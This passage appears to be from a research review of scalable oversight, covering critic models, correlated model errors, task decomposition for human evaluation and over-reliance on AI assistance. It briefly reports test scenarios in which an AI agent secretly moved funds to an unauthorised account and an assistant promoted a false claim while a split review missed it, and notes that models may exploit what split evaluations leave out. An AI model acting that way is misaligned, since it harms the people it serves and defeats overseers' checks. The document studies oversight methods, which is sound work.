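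The best balance between missed flaws and false alarms is less clear when critics assist the people whose ratings train a model. Both errors distort the ratings, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which mixture would produce the best model. To find out, they would have had to collect separate ratings for each critic setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

### What it means when a critic finds nothing

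When a critic reports no flaws, the evaluator has some reason to think better of the answer, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic catches 60% of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms. It flags 18 answers and passes the other 82, including 12 flawed ones. So about 15% of the answers it passes are flawed, which is half the 30% rate among all the answers.

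More generally, if a share b of answers is flawed, the critic catches a share c of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, the flawed share of the answers it passes is

b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

A critic whose objections are very reliable can still miss many flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, with one sound request and one based on a flawed premise in each pair. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, nobody asked the models to look for problems. They objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones. If 30% of requests were flawed, about 97% of objections would be justified, but about 18% of the requests without an objection would be flawed.

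OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, so most get a clean review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. This is riskier because the reviewer is set to avoid false alarms, so it may leave out suspected problems that it would report under a more sensitive setting.

Running the critic again helps only if the second run catches flaws that the first missed. In the example with 100 answers, if a second run independently caught 60% of the flawed ones, both runs would miss only about five, or 6% of the answers that passed twice. But the second run adds nothing if the critic misses the same 12 flaws each time. This happened in the clinical study, where the three runs always agreed.

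### Critics that share the answering model's blind spots

A different critic may help more than a second run of the same one if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

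Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers. The model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Newer studies found similar overlaps. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

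That last figure is somewhat encouraging for critiques. A critic with an unusual but correct objection only has to persuade an evaluator who can check it, even if most other critics disagree. Still, the evaluator would have to recognise the one good objection among many bad ones. Also, with 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, some correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

A model may also overlook mistakes in its own work that it would catch in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors as part of their own output and as text from outside. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error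 reduced this failure rate by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed. Developers who use one model as both author and critic can probably avoid much of this problem by presenting the answer as someone else's work, though this won't help when the model makes a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

OpenAI's code reviewer shares its underlying model with Codex. In a test on known issues, it caught a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. This could be because the reviewer and Codex share blind spots, or because people and Codex produce different kinds of bugs. Developers act on the reviewer's comments at similar rates for both kinds of code, but that comparison covers only the flaws it reported. The test included only flaws that people had already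 confirmed, so neither measure would count a flaw that Codex, the reviewer and the engineers all overlooked.

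## How does splitting work into parts help people judge it, and by how much?

Decomposition assigns someone to every part of an output, including parts a critic would skip, but relatively few experiments have measured whether this helps people judge better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that tests of oversight schemes in general remain limited.

### Amplification, step by step

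Amplification starts with a person and a model that can't yet give useful answers. The person receives a question and asks the model a subquestion to help answer it, then reads the model's answer and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question. The model then trains on pairs of original questions and final answers, so that it learns to produce on its own the answers the person reached with its help.

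At first the model's answers are useless, and the person can answer only questions easy enough to handle alone. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then pass easy subquestions to the model and answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. Christiano and colleagues call the person H, the model X and the two working together Amplify^H(X). Training brings X closer to Amplify^H(X), but improving X also improves Amplify^H(X), so the model has something better to imitate as long as its help still benefits the person.

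If training goes well, the model approximates the answers of a very large team of people, each of whom hands subquestions to others. If everyone asked five subquestions and the questions passed down four levels, the bottom level would have 5⁴ = 625 people.

No person could take part in all of these exchanges, so the researchers train another model to imitate the person's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers. This imitator produces most of the training examples. The person still has to supply some new examples throughout training, because the answers they respond to change as X learns.

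The person might start looking for the largest risks in Christiano and colleagues' hundred-page design document, without reading it, by asking for the design's main components and then what could go wrong with each one. If one component is the power supply, whoever gets that question might ask which parts depend on it, and then whether there is a backup. Someone can answer the question about the backup from a single passage. Each person combines the answers they asked for and passes the result back up. The person at the top compares the risks of the components without having seen the passage about the backup.

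The researchers tested amplification on five artificial tasks. In one of them, a table lists 64 positions and gives the next position for each, and the question is where a series of moves will lead. To find the position after 13 moves, the procedure asks where six moves lead from the start, asks where six more lead from there, and then looks up one further move. With σ(x) as the position that follows x, this is

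σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

Each question about six moves splits into two questions about three moves, and so on until only single look-ups remain.

The model learned all five tasks nearly as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task. This suggests that teaching a model to split questions can take far fewer examples than providing the answers.

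However, these experiments had no human participants, and a hand-written program did the splitting. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. Eight years later, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still called it unclear whether amplification and related proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise.

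Amplification also discards the subquestions after training. The trained model answers the original question directly, and may use a completely different method from the person's. An evaluator who doubts the answer about the design document therefore has no smaller answers to check unless someone asks the subquestions again.

### Judging a book summary without reading the book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a simpler form of decomposition to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed algorithm split the task, so nobody had to think of subquestions, but people did the judging.

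The algorithm cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 450 words. An average book produced about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, and the algorithm joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again. This left about 20 summaries, which the model usually reduced to a single summary of the whole book in two more rounds. A passage from late in a novel can be hard to follow alone, so the algorithm also gave the model as many of the preceding summaries from the same round as would fit.

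Contractors wrote some example summaries and compared pairs of model-written summaries, choosing the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the summariser, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They treated each summary as a separate task with its own reward.

At every level, the contractors judged a summary only against the text the model had summarised. For a summary of a passage, that text was the original passage from the book. For the final summary of the book, it was a handful of shorter summaries written by the model, so a contractor could rate a summary of an entire novel without reading the novel.

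Splitting the work into parts saved a great deal of time. Contractors took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and over an hour more to write a summary. Reading and summarizing the text for one step generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimated that the human time needed for 100,000 of their examples and comparisons would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

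To test whether such quick judgements had produced a good summariser, the researchers had two contractors read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. The contractors wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries and each other's out of seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a six, and more than 15% received a five. Some human summaries scored no higher, but on average they were significantly better. The model's summaries included many of the important events but often read like lists. Its full-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries at any single step, because mistakes at each level carried through to the end.

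These ratings show that people can train a model to do a long task passably while judging only short pieces of it. They don't show how much quality was lost because the raters didn't read the books. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to train a second model on ratings from people who had, which they thought was probably infeasible at the time. Decomposition made each judgement more than 50 times cheaper, so it could be the better use of the same budget even if the judgements were considerably less reliable than a reader's.

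Most of the benefit seems to have come from the lower levels. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the summaries that combined them, did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. They found that contractors agreed less often when working from less coherent summaries, so judgements near the top may have been poorer.

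The researchers would have preferred evaluators to use the lower summaries as an aid and consult the book when something looked contradictory or confusing. They decided against this partly because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Many current models can read a whole novel at once and don't need the tree of summaries to write about it. But a person still needs 12 hours to read the novel, so the tree may now be more useful for checking a summary than for producing one. If the final summary states an isolated fact, the evaluator can trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage.

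General summaries tend to leave out details needed to answer a particular question. In a small trial with 100 questions about books and films, Wu and colleagues gave the model the question at every step and told it to answer the question or, if it couldn't, to summarise whatever was relevant. By their own count, the final text correctly answered 29 questions, compared with 10 when the model summarised without being given the question. This method is closer to how amplification would treat a long document, but the model has to go through the whole text again for each new question.

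### Repairing programs in parts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tested whether the same person deals better with the same faulty output when it is split into parts, which the book experiment did not test. They used programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult competition problems.

The researchers randomly selected 30 problems where GPT-4's program failed at least one test. A model then rewrote each program as several short functions, each with a description of its subtask. The rewriting was not supposed to fix anything, so the researchers checked that the old and new versions gave the same outputs on the test cases. If eight attempts failed, they would keep the original. The rewritten programs were easier to read but still had the faults.

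Thirty programmers, mainly college students, spent 177 hours repairing programs. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level problems on the practice site LeetCode but rarely hard ones. Nobody worked on the same problem twice.

| Programs that passed every test after repair | Original program | Program split into subtasks |
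|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% |

Wen and colleagues report that people solved "33.3% more problems" with the split programs, by which they mean percentage points. Each group repaired ten more of the 30 programs. Non-experts went from 9 repairs to 19, more than double, and experts went from 17 to 27, an increase of about 59%. Non-experts with the split programs did about as well as experts with the originals, at 19 repairs to 17.

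People also worked faster with the split programs. Non-experts took 12 minutes, rather than 40 with the original programs, to get their programs to pass 68% of the tests on average. Experts worked 2.4 times as fast. The timings are a little puzzling, because participants were told to stop after 30 minutes, yet the paper reports that unassisted repairs took at least 68 minutes for experts and 74 for non-experts.

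Nearly all of the benefit was on hard problems, defined as those that took non-experts more than 40 minutes. Splitting barely helped with problems that took less than 25 minutes. This makes sense if splitting mainly saves the effort of working out how a complicated program fits together. But grouping problems by time may exaggerate the contrast, because some will have taken a long time partly through bad luck, such as an unsuitable programmer, and would probably have gone better on a second attempt even without help.

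Some of the split programs put special cases into their own functions, so people could quickly check them and move on to the main calculation. In one problem about piles of objects, the program handled two special cases in separate functions, and participants soon noticed that it had missed a third. In another, about opening and closing doors, the function names showed that the program treated each door independently. The doors in the problem affected one another, so people could see that the approach was wrong before they read the details.

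The missing case is an omission from the whole program, and the mistake about the doors is in how the parts fit together, so neither flaw lies within a single function. People found them because the same person saw every function along with the original problem. Three people judging one function each, as in the frost example, might have approved every function.

The participants also had an easier job than most evaluators. They knew the program needed debugging, so they did not have to decide whether it was sound. They could submit repairs as they worked, and stopped once the program passed all the hidden tests. Someone rating an essay or a research plan has no such tests. Wen and colleagues note that they did not try problems with subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and that even their non-experts were fairly skilled.

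They did test whether splitting helps tell good programs from faulty ones, but only with models as the judges. On one set of problems, GPT-4 correctly judged 10.2% of its own programs as originally written and 42.9% after they were split. Only 18.3% of the originals passed all the tests, so a judge who called every program faulty would have scored much higher. The increase may therefore mean only that GPT-4 became more willing to reject programs.

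### What makes one split better than another

A program can be split in many ways, and Wen and colleagues wanted to choose the one that would help people most. They defined the assistive value of a split program as

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt,

where Aₜ is the program after t minutes of repair, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the time allowed. The value is the area under a graph of the program's quality as someone works on it, so it rewards both a better result and an earlier one.

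Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests, and people have 30 minutes to repair it. With one split, a programmer finds the fault after 20 minutes, and the program passes every test from then on. The split's assistive value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 18. With another split, the programmer finds the fault after 10 minutes, for a value of 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. Both programmers succeed, but the second split is more helpful because the program is repaired sooner.

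The researchers had people repair several versions of the same programs, measured the assistive value of each version, and asked the participants what had helped or hindered them. They then chose five pairs of better and worse splits as examples for GPT-4. GPT-4 used these examples to critique and revise new splits and to pick the most promising one.

Smaller pieces were not necessarily better. The researchers also tried a mechanical rule that moved every loop and if-statement into its own function. On one set of problems, this produced an average of 4.5 functions per program, compared with 3.1 for the splits based on people's experience, and the individual functions were simpler. Yet people repaired programs faster and more successfully with the splits based on experience. Programmers presumably spend more time working out how very small functions connect.

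People also could not tell in advance which split would help more. The researchers showed three programmers pairs of splits, without asking them to repair anything. The majority chose the split with the higher assistive value 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-4 chose correctly 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with them.

This is a problem for anyone designing a decomposition by asking evaluators what they would find clearest. It also makes evaluators' approval of a new interface rather weak evidence that they will judge better with it. Measuring assistive value avoids the problem, but only where the result can be scored. Tests can score a program, but to score an essay, the developers would need a trusted judgement of its quality, which is what they were trying to obtain.

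Layout matters for other kinds of output too. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports a controlled study in which people checked a language model's reasoning more accurately and faster in interactive formats than as ordinary text. As in the programming study, each person still had access to the whole line of reasoning.

### Dividing the judgement among specialists

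Some outputs are hard to judge because they require knowledge that no single person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the judgement among experts in different fields without splitting the task itself. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem is not heart disease.

Their method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers choose one specialist at random and ask only whether the option from that field is correct. A "yes" answers the question, while a "no" only rules out that option.

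The rulings can reveal how often a model is right, even if nobody knows the answers to the questions. Suppose there are K options, and consider only the questions where the specialist said no. A correct answer from the model never matches the option ruled out. A wrong answer matches it one time in K − 1 on average, because the specialist was chosen at random and the option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. So if h is the share of the model's answers that match the option ruled out,

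accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × h.

With four options, a model that chose the ruled-out option on 10% of questions would have an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%.

A ruling gives less information than a full answer, so an equally precise estimate takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rulings for each full answer, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. This is about 3.9 rulings for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 for 16 options and 20% accuracy.

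Yin and colleagues had this problem with a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among 16 industries. Full answers gave an estimated accuracy of 19.35%. Rulings alone, with 15 for each full answer, gave 10.75%, with a typical standard deviation of more than 16 percentage points. The method worked much better on a task of classifying medical abstracts by type of disease, where the estimates were 70.38% from full answers and 68.79% from rulings. Combining the two kinds of label, with more weight on whichever was more precise, gave 69.71% and a smaller error than either alone.

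The researchers also used the rulings to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They tried two ways of scoring with the rulings and reported whichever worked better, so the results may somewhat overstate the improvement.

Yin and colleagues used no specialists and instead generated the rulings from the known answers, so every ruling was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula multiplies the effect of those mistakes. Suppose 5% of the "no" rulings in the four-option example reject the correct answer. A model that is right 70% of the time would then choose the ruled-out option on 13% of questions instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy would fall to 61%. Specialists' fields may also overlap, and many tasks have no fixed list of options.

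The method is better suited to measuring or training a model than to approving a particular answer. If a model diagnoses kidney disease and the cardiologist rules out heart disease, the treating doctor learns very little about whether the diagnosis is right. Asking every specialist about their own option would settle the question, provided they were all reliable, but it would take several times as much expert time.

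*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement that takes less human effort, in which a task is split up and only the hard pieces go to people. It leaves open which tasks can usefully be split and how to split them while preserving the purpose of oversight. If a model decides which pieces are hard enough to need a person, people may never see a flaw in a piece it wrongly classes as easy.

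## Which flaws does decomposition leave undetected?

When people check an output in parts, they can miss a flaw in four places. The flaw may be inside a part, where the checker overlooks it. It may be in how the task was divided, if a question that mattered was left out. It may be in how two parts fit together, even if each is sound on its own. Or it may be in the final step, if whoever combines the answers draws the wrong conclusion from correct parts. More careful checkers help mainly with flaws inside a part.

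### Flaws inside a part

The averaging function in the frost program crashes on an empty file, and the person checking it may not think of empty files. Splitting the program probably makes this oversight less likely, because the checker has less to read. But splitting also requires more judgements, and each one can be wrong.

Suppose a program has 100 functions, and the verdict on each has a 99% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 verdicts are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

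The effect of these mistakes depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose a program passes only if every function passes, and checkers wrongly object to 2% of sound functions. A flawless program with 100 functions then has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one false alarm. If just one function is faulty, and its checker has a 90% chance of catching the fault, the chance of missing it stays at 10% however many functions the program has. But developers learn very little from a rejection, because the faulty program fails about 99% of the time and the sound one fails 87% of the time. Someone has to investigate each objection to find out which program they have.

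Independence here means that one wrong verdict doesn't make another more likely. Real mistakes tend to cluster, for example when one tired person checks everything or all the checkers follow the same ambiguous instruction. Clustering makes a perfect set of verdicts more likely, even when the average stays at one wrong verdict per program. If a checker gets everything right on 99 days and everything wrong on the hundredth, all the verdicts on a program are right 99% of the time, rather than 37%.

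Repeated checks help most when mistakes are independent. Ought found that even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so in 2019 it began giving the same subtask to several people and having them vote. If three people check each function and the majority decides, the false alarm rate per function falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and the chance of any false alarm across 100 sound functions falls from 87% to 11%. But if one sound function in every hundred, on average, contains something odd that misleads everyone, the chance of at least one false alarm stays at 63% or more, however many people vote.

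Majority voting also catches fewer of the flaws that most people miss. If each checker has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, at least two out of three will notice it only about 22% of the time. Acting on any single objection would raise that to 66% but nearly triple the false alarms.

### How well people judged single steps

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert could only choose a claim they thought was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. They then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

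Some judges saw one subclaim and its quotations. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and had to assume the subclaims were true. On average, seven or eight people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

The analysis covers arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the most favourable settings, step-by-step judgement accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Under these settings, a step passed if roughly the most sceptical of its judges gave it more than a 23% chance of being valid.

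Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. When it used the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than the 51% from calling every claim false. People gave very different estimates for the same step and tended to believe claims, including false ones. The experiment also did not show that arguments with subclaims worked better than those that went straight from quotations to the main claim.

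These arguments had only about four steps each, so the results suggest that assuming 99% reliability is optimistic for judgements about texts. Checking a short function against a precise description may well be easier.

### Questions nobody asks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a test in which an AI agent had secretly moved funds to an unauthorised account. To help people review the agent's work, another model split the review into 14 subtasks on details such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification. It answered all 14 itself with high confidence and sent none to a person. None of the subtasks involved checking whether the agent was acting suspiciously, so the theft could have gone undetected even if all 14 answers were correct.

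In another test, an assistant was promoting a false claim. The split included a check of the claim, but the two questions people received were about its sources and alternative motives, not directly about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

The study recommends that every split include the step that determines the final answer. That would have helped in both tests, where the reviewers knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for. The advice is harder to follow when someone asks for the largest risks in a design document, because the largest risk may be one that nobody has thought of. The study also suggests a limit of five or six subtasks, since people lose track of how 10 or more fit together. But Leike and colleagues required the subtasks to cover every aspect of the output, which is harder with a shorter list.

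A split can also include the right question in a form that nobody can answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model divide questions and answer each subquestion separately. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. If the original question is whether two bands have the same number of members, for example, "How many members does the other band have?" is useless by itself. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion instead of correcting it. Unlike a missing question, this kind of mistake is fairly easy to notice, because the subquestion gets no useful answer.

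### Flaws between parts

The simplest way to catch the mix-up of Fahrenheit and Celsius in the frost program is to state the units in each function's description. If the descriptions give different units, anyone who compares them can see the mismatch, and if they give the same units, one of the functions will fail its own check. But the functions might still differ in a way that no description mentions, such as whether they treat a missing reading as zero.

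Checking every pair of functions would catch more of these disagreements, but a program with n functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 functions have 4,950. With a false alarm rate of 2% per pair, checking a correct program of that size would produce about 99 false alarms on average. The checkers could still miss a flaw that appears only when three functions interact.

Something similar happens with texts when the relevant evidence is spread out. In the film review experiment, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which Ought explains could mean either schoolchildren or immature adults. The reviewer meant adults, as various remarks in the review suggested, including one that a member of the group was a college graduate. But it was hard to fit enough of these remarks into a short quotation.

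True claims failed for the same reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film innovative without ever calling it innovative, and a few short quotations may not convey the overall effect. Longer excerpts would help, but they would also give each judge more to read, which decomposition is supposed to avoid.

### Wrong conclusions from correct answers

Another false claim in the experiment was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. But the subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban, which together seem to prove the claim.

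Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of its settings. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that some key evidence was missing. The opposing expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation showed what was missing. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert make claims as well as quote the text, but did not test this.

Contradictory answers are easier to deal with. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the hand-written program returned a question mark when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive, and a person combining answers could do the same. This would not help with the Chinese ban, where the subclaims were consistent but did not establish the conclusion.

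### Answers that do not depend on the steps

A model may write out correct steps but reach its answer for some other reason. An evaluator who checks the steps would find nothing wrong and still not know why the model gave that answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful by having the model answer subquestions separately. Suppose a user asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that they think the answer is no. In ordinary reasoning, that remark stays in the model's context and may influence any of the steps. In the separated version, the model first lists subquestions, such as when each band formed. It then answers each one in a new context that contains neither the user's opinion nor the other subquestions. Finally, it receives the original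 question with all the subanswers and chooses an answer.

The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, which Anthropic released in 2023.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
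|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Answers that change after someone inserts a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 4.2 percentage points, but more than halved the accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer. Subtracting these losses from the ordinary scores gives about 73% accuracy after a wrong suggestion, compared with about 65% for ordinary reasoning. Subquestions in a single context did worse than ordinary reasoning on this test, so the benefit seems to come from the separation rather than the question-and-answer format. The remaining loss may arise in the final step, where the model receives the original question again and can ignore subanswers that don't fit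 the suggestion.

None of the three methods lost much accuracy from another source of bias, which was making "A" the correct choice in every worked example.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider it an improvement that inserted mistakes changed more answers, since this shows that the answers depended more on the stated steps. But this dependence also carries mistakes from the steps into the answers, so it is worthwhile only if someone checks the steps carefully. The experiment had no human checkers, so it does not show whether people would catch more flaws. It also covered only one model and four sets of questions, and the researchers could not directly observe how the model actually reasoned.

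The later paper *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a stricter final step, in which the prompt tells the model to treat every subanswer as correct and use no other information. This should leave less room for hidden bias in that step, but it also discourages the model from pointing out that an important subquestion is missing.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes tests of a whole chain of reasoning from tests of its individual steps, and proposes a measure that covers both. A test of the whole chain can show that the reasoning affects the answer, but not how much each step matters. If evaluators with limited time knew how much each step matters, they could check the most influential ones first. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that splitting a question does not supply knowledge a model lacks, but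 helps the model answer "I don't know."

### Can every hard task be split?

Most of these problems would be manageable if every task had a good split that someone could find. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely for many complex tasks. A person who can't answer a question can usually ask what considerations bear on it, and then divide each of those. In their transit example, each question leads to an easier one. Comparing the costs of two designs leads to comparing maintenance costs, and then to looking for similar projects. Weighing immediate costs against distant ones leads to estimating interest rates on debt.

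They also point out that organisations often achieve more than individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, because they have no conflicting interests and can work one after another.

The main argument against decomposition is that some problems require one person to understand many things at once. An engineer may solve a problem in a laser by changing the software, or by discovering that the customer never needed such a precise laser. Someone who receives only the question about the laser is unlikely to find either solution. The person dividing the task could ask better questions only if they already had much of the understanding that the answers were supposed to provide. This problem remains even when the people involved have no conflicting interests, because it is hard for each person to pass on what they have understood.

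A person who works alone for a year also proceeds in small steps, but remembers the earlier ones, including details that seemed unimportant at the time and would not have gone into a short answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

Evaluation probably needs a better split than amplification does. A split that helps with most questions may be good enough for amplification, but a model trained on verdicts from a split evaluation may exploit whatever the split leaves out.

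Ought's earlier experiments were partly an attempt to find out how hard it is to split up a task. In one series (Ought, 2018), groups of seven to ten people answered reading comprehension questions from a US university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each small contribution. Questions that would take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and concluded that this kind of work was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

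In another series, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes before passing their notes to the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. The experiment can't show how many of the failures were due to dividing the work, because 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts and some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone.

By 2019, Ought was testing whether a judge who could read at most 650 characters could choose between two experts who had read a whole album review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge used the same process to decide which expert's answer was honest. Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching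 a final answer. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agreed to explore only one line of questions and concede the rest. This made it possible to finish but left most of the subquestions unchecked.

Ought had hoped to show that accuracy improves as arguments gain more levels, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Its film review arguments had at most two levels, too few to test whether adding levels improves accuracy, and it ended its experiments on dividing evaluations at the end of 2019.

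## Do evaluators check the help they are given, or defer to it?

Critiques and decomposition both depend on people rejecting help that is wrong. Accepting an assistant's wrong judgement is called over-reliance, and ignoring or rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. The judges in Ought's film review experiment tended to believe what they read, including false claims, and people may be even more inclined to believe a model that is usually right.

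### How help can raise accuracy and still do harm

An average can hide both mistakes. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about rating AI answers with an AI assistant's help, Bridgers (2024) describes a trial that looks promising because raters score higher on average with help. In the cases where the assistant is wrong, however, they do worse than they would have done alone.

An earlier experiment produced this pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some had no help, some saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and some saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false. The verdict in the explanations was correct 78% of the time.

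| Claims judged correctly | No help | Wikipedia paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims where the explanation was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims where the explanation was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations helped about as much as the paragraphs, and people spent one minute per claim with them instead of two and a half. But when an explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted the model.

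Suppose an assistant is right in a share p of cases, and its help raises people's accuracy by g where it is right and lowers it by h where it is wrong. The average accuracy then changes by

p × g − (1 − p) × h.

In this experiment, correct help raised accuracy by 26 percentage points and wrong help lowered it by 14, so help raises average accuracy whenever it is correct more than 14/40, or 35%, of the time. An assistant that was wrong more often than right could still have raised the average, provided people trusted it as much. A higher average is therefore weak evidence that people are checking the help they get.

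Over-reliance is particularly harmful in training because it leads different raters to make the same mistakes, and collecting more ratings does not correct them. Suppose five people judge a claim independently, each with a 49% chance of being right, which was the accuracy of unaided workers on the claims that had wrong explanations. The majority is right about 48% of the time. If a convincing explanation lowers each person's chance to 35%, the majority is right only about 24% of the time.

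GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably explain far fewer of these claims wrongly. But people would not necessarily be better at noticing the remaining errors.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The Google DeepMind trial in *Human-AI Complementarity* tested which kinds of help lead to over-reliance. Its raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers was accurate. The researchers took the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer for each sentence.

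The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this role. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence and quotes the most relevant passages. It then explains whether the quotes support each claim, gives a verdict on each one, and calls the sentence accurate only if every claim is. The assistant therefore uses decomposition, although a model completes all the subtasks.

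The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence. If 30 of 40 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the assistant's confidence was 75%.

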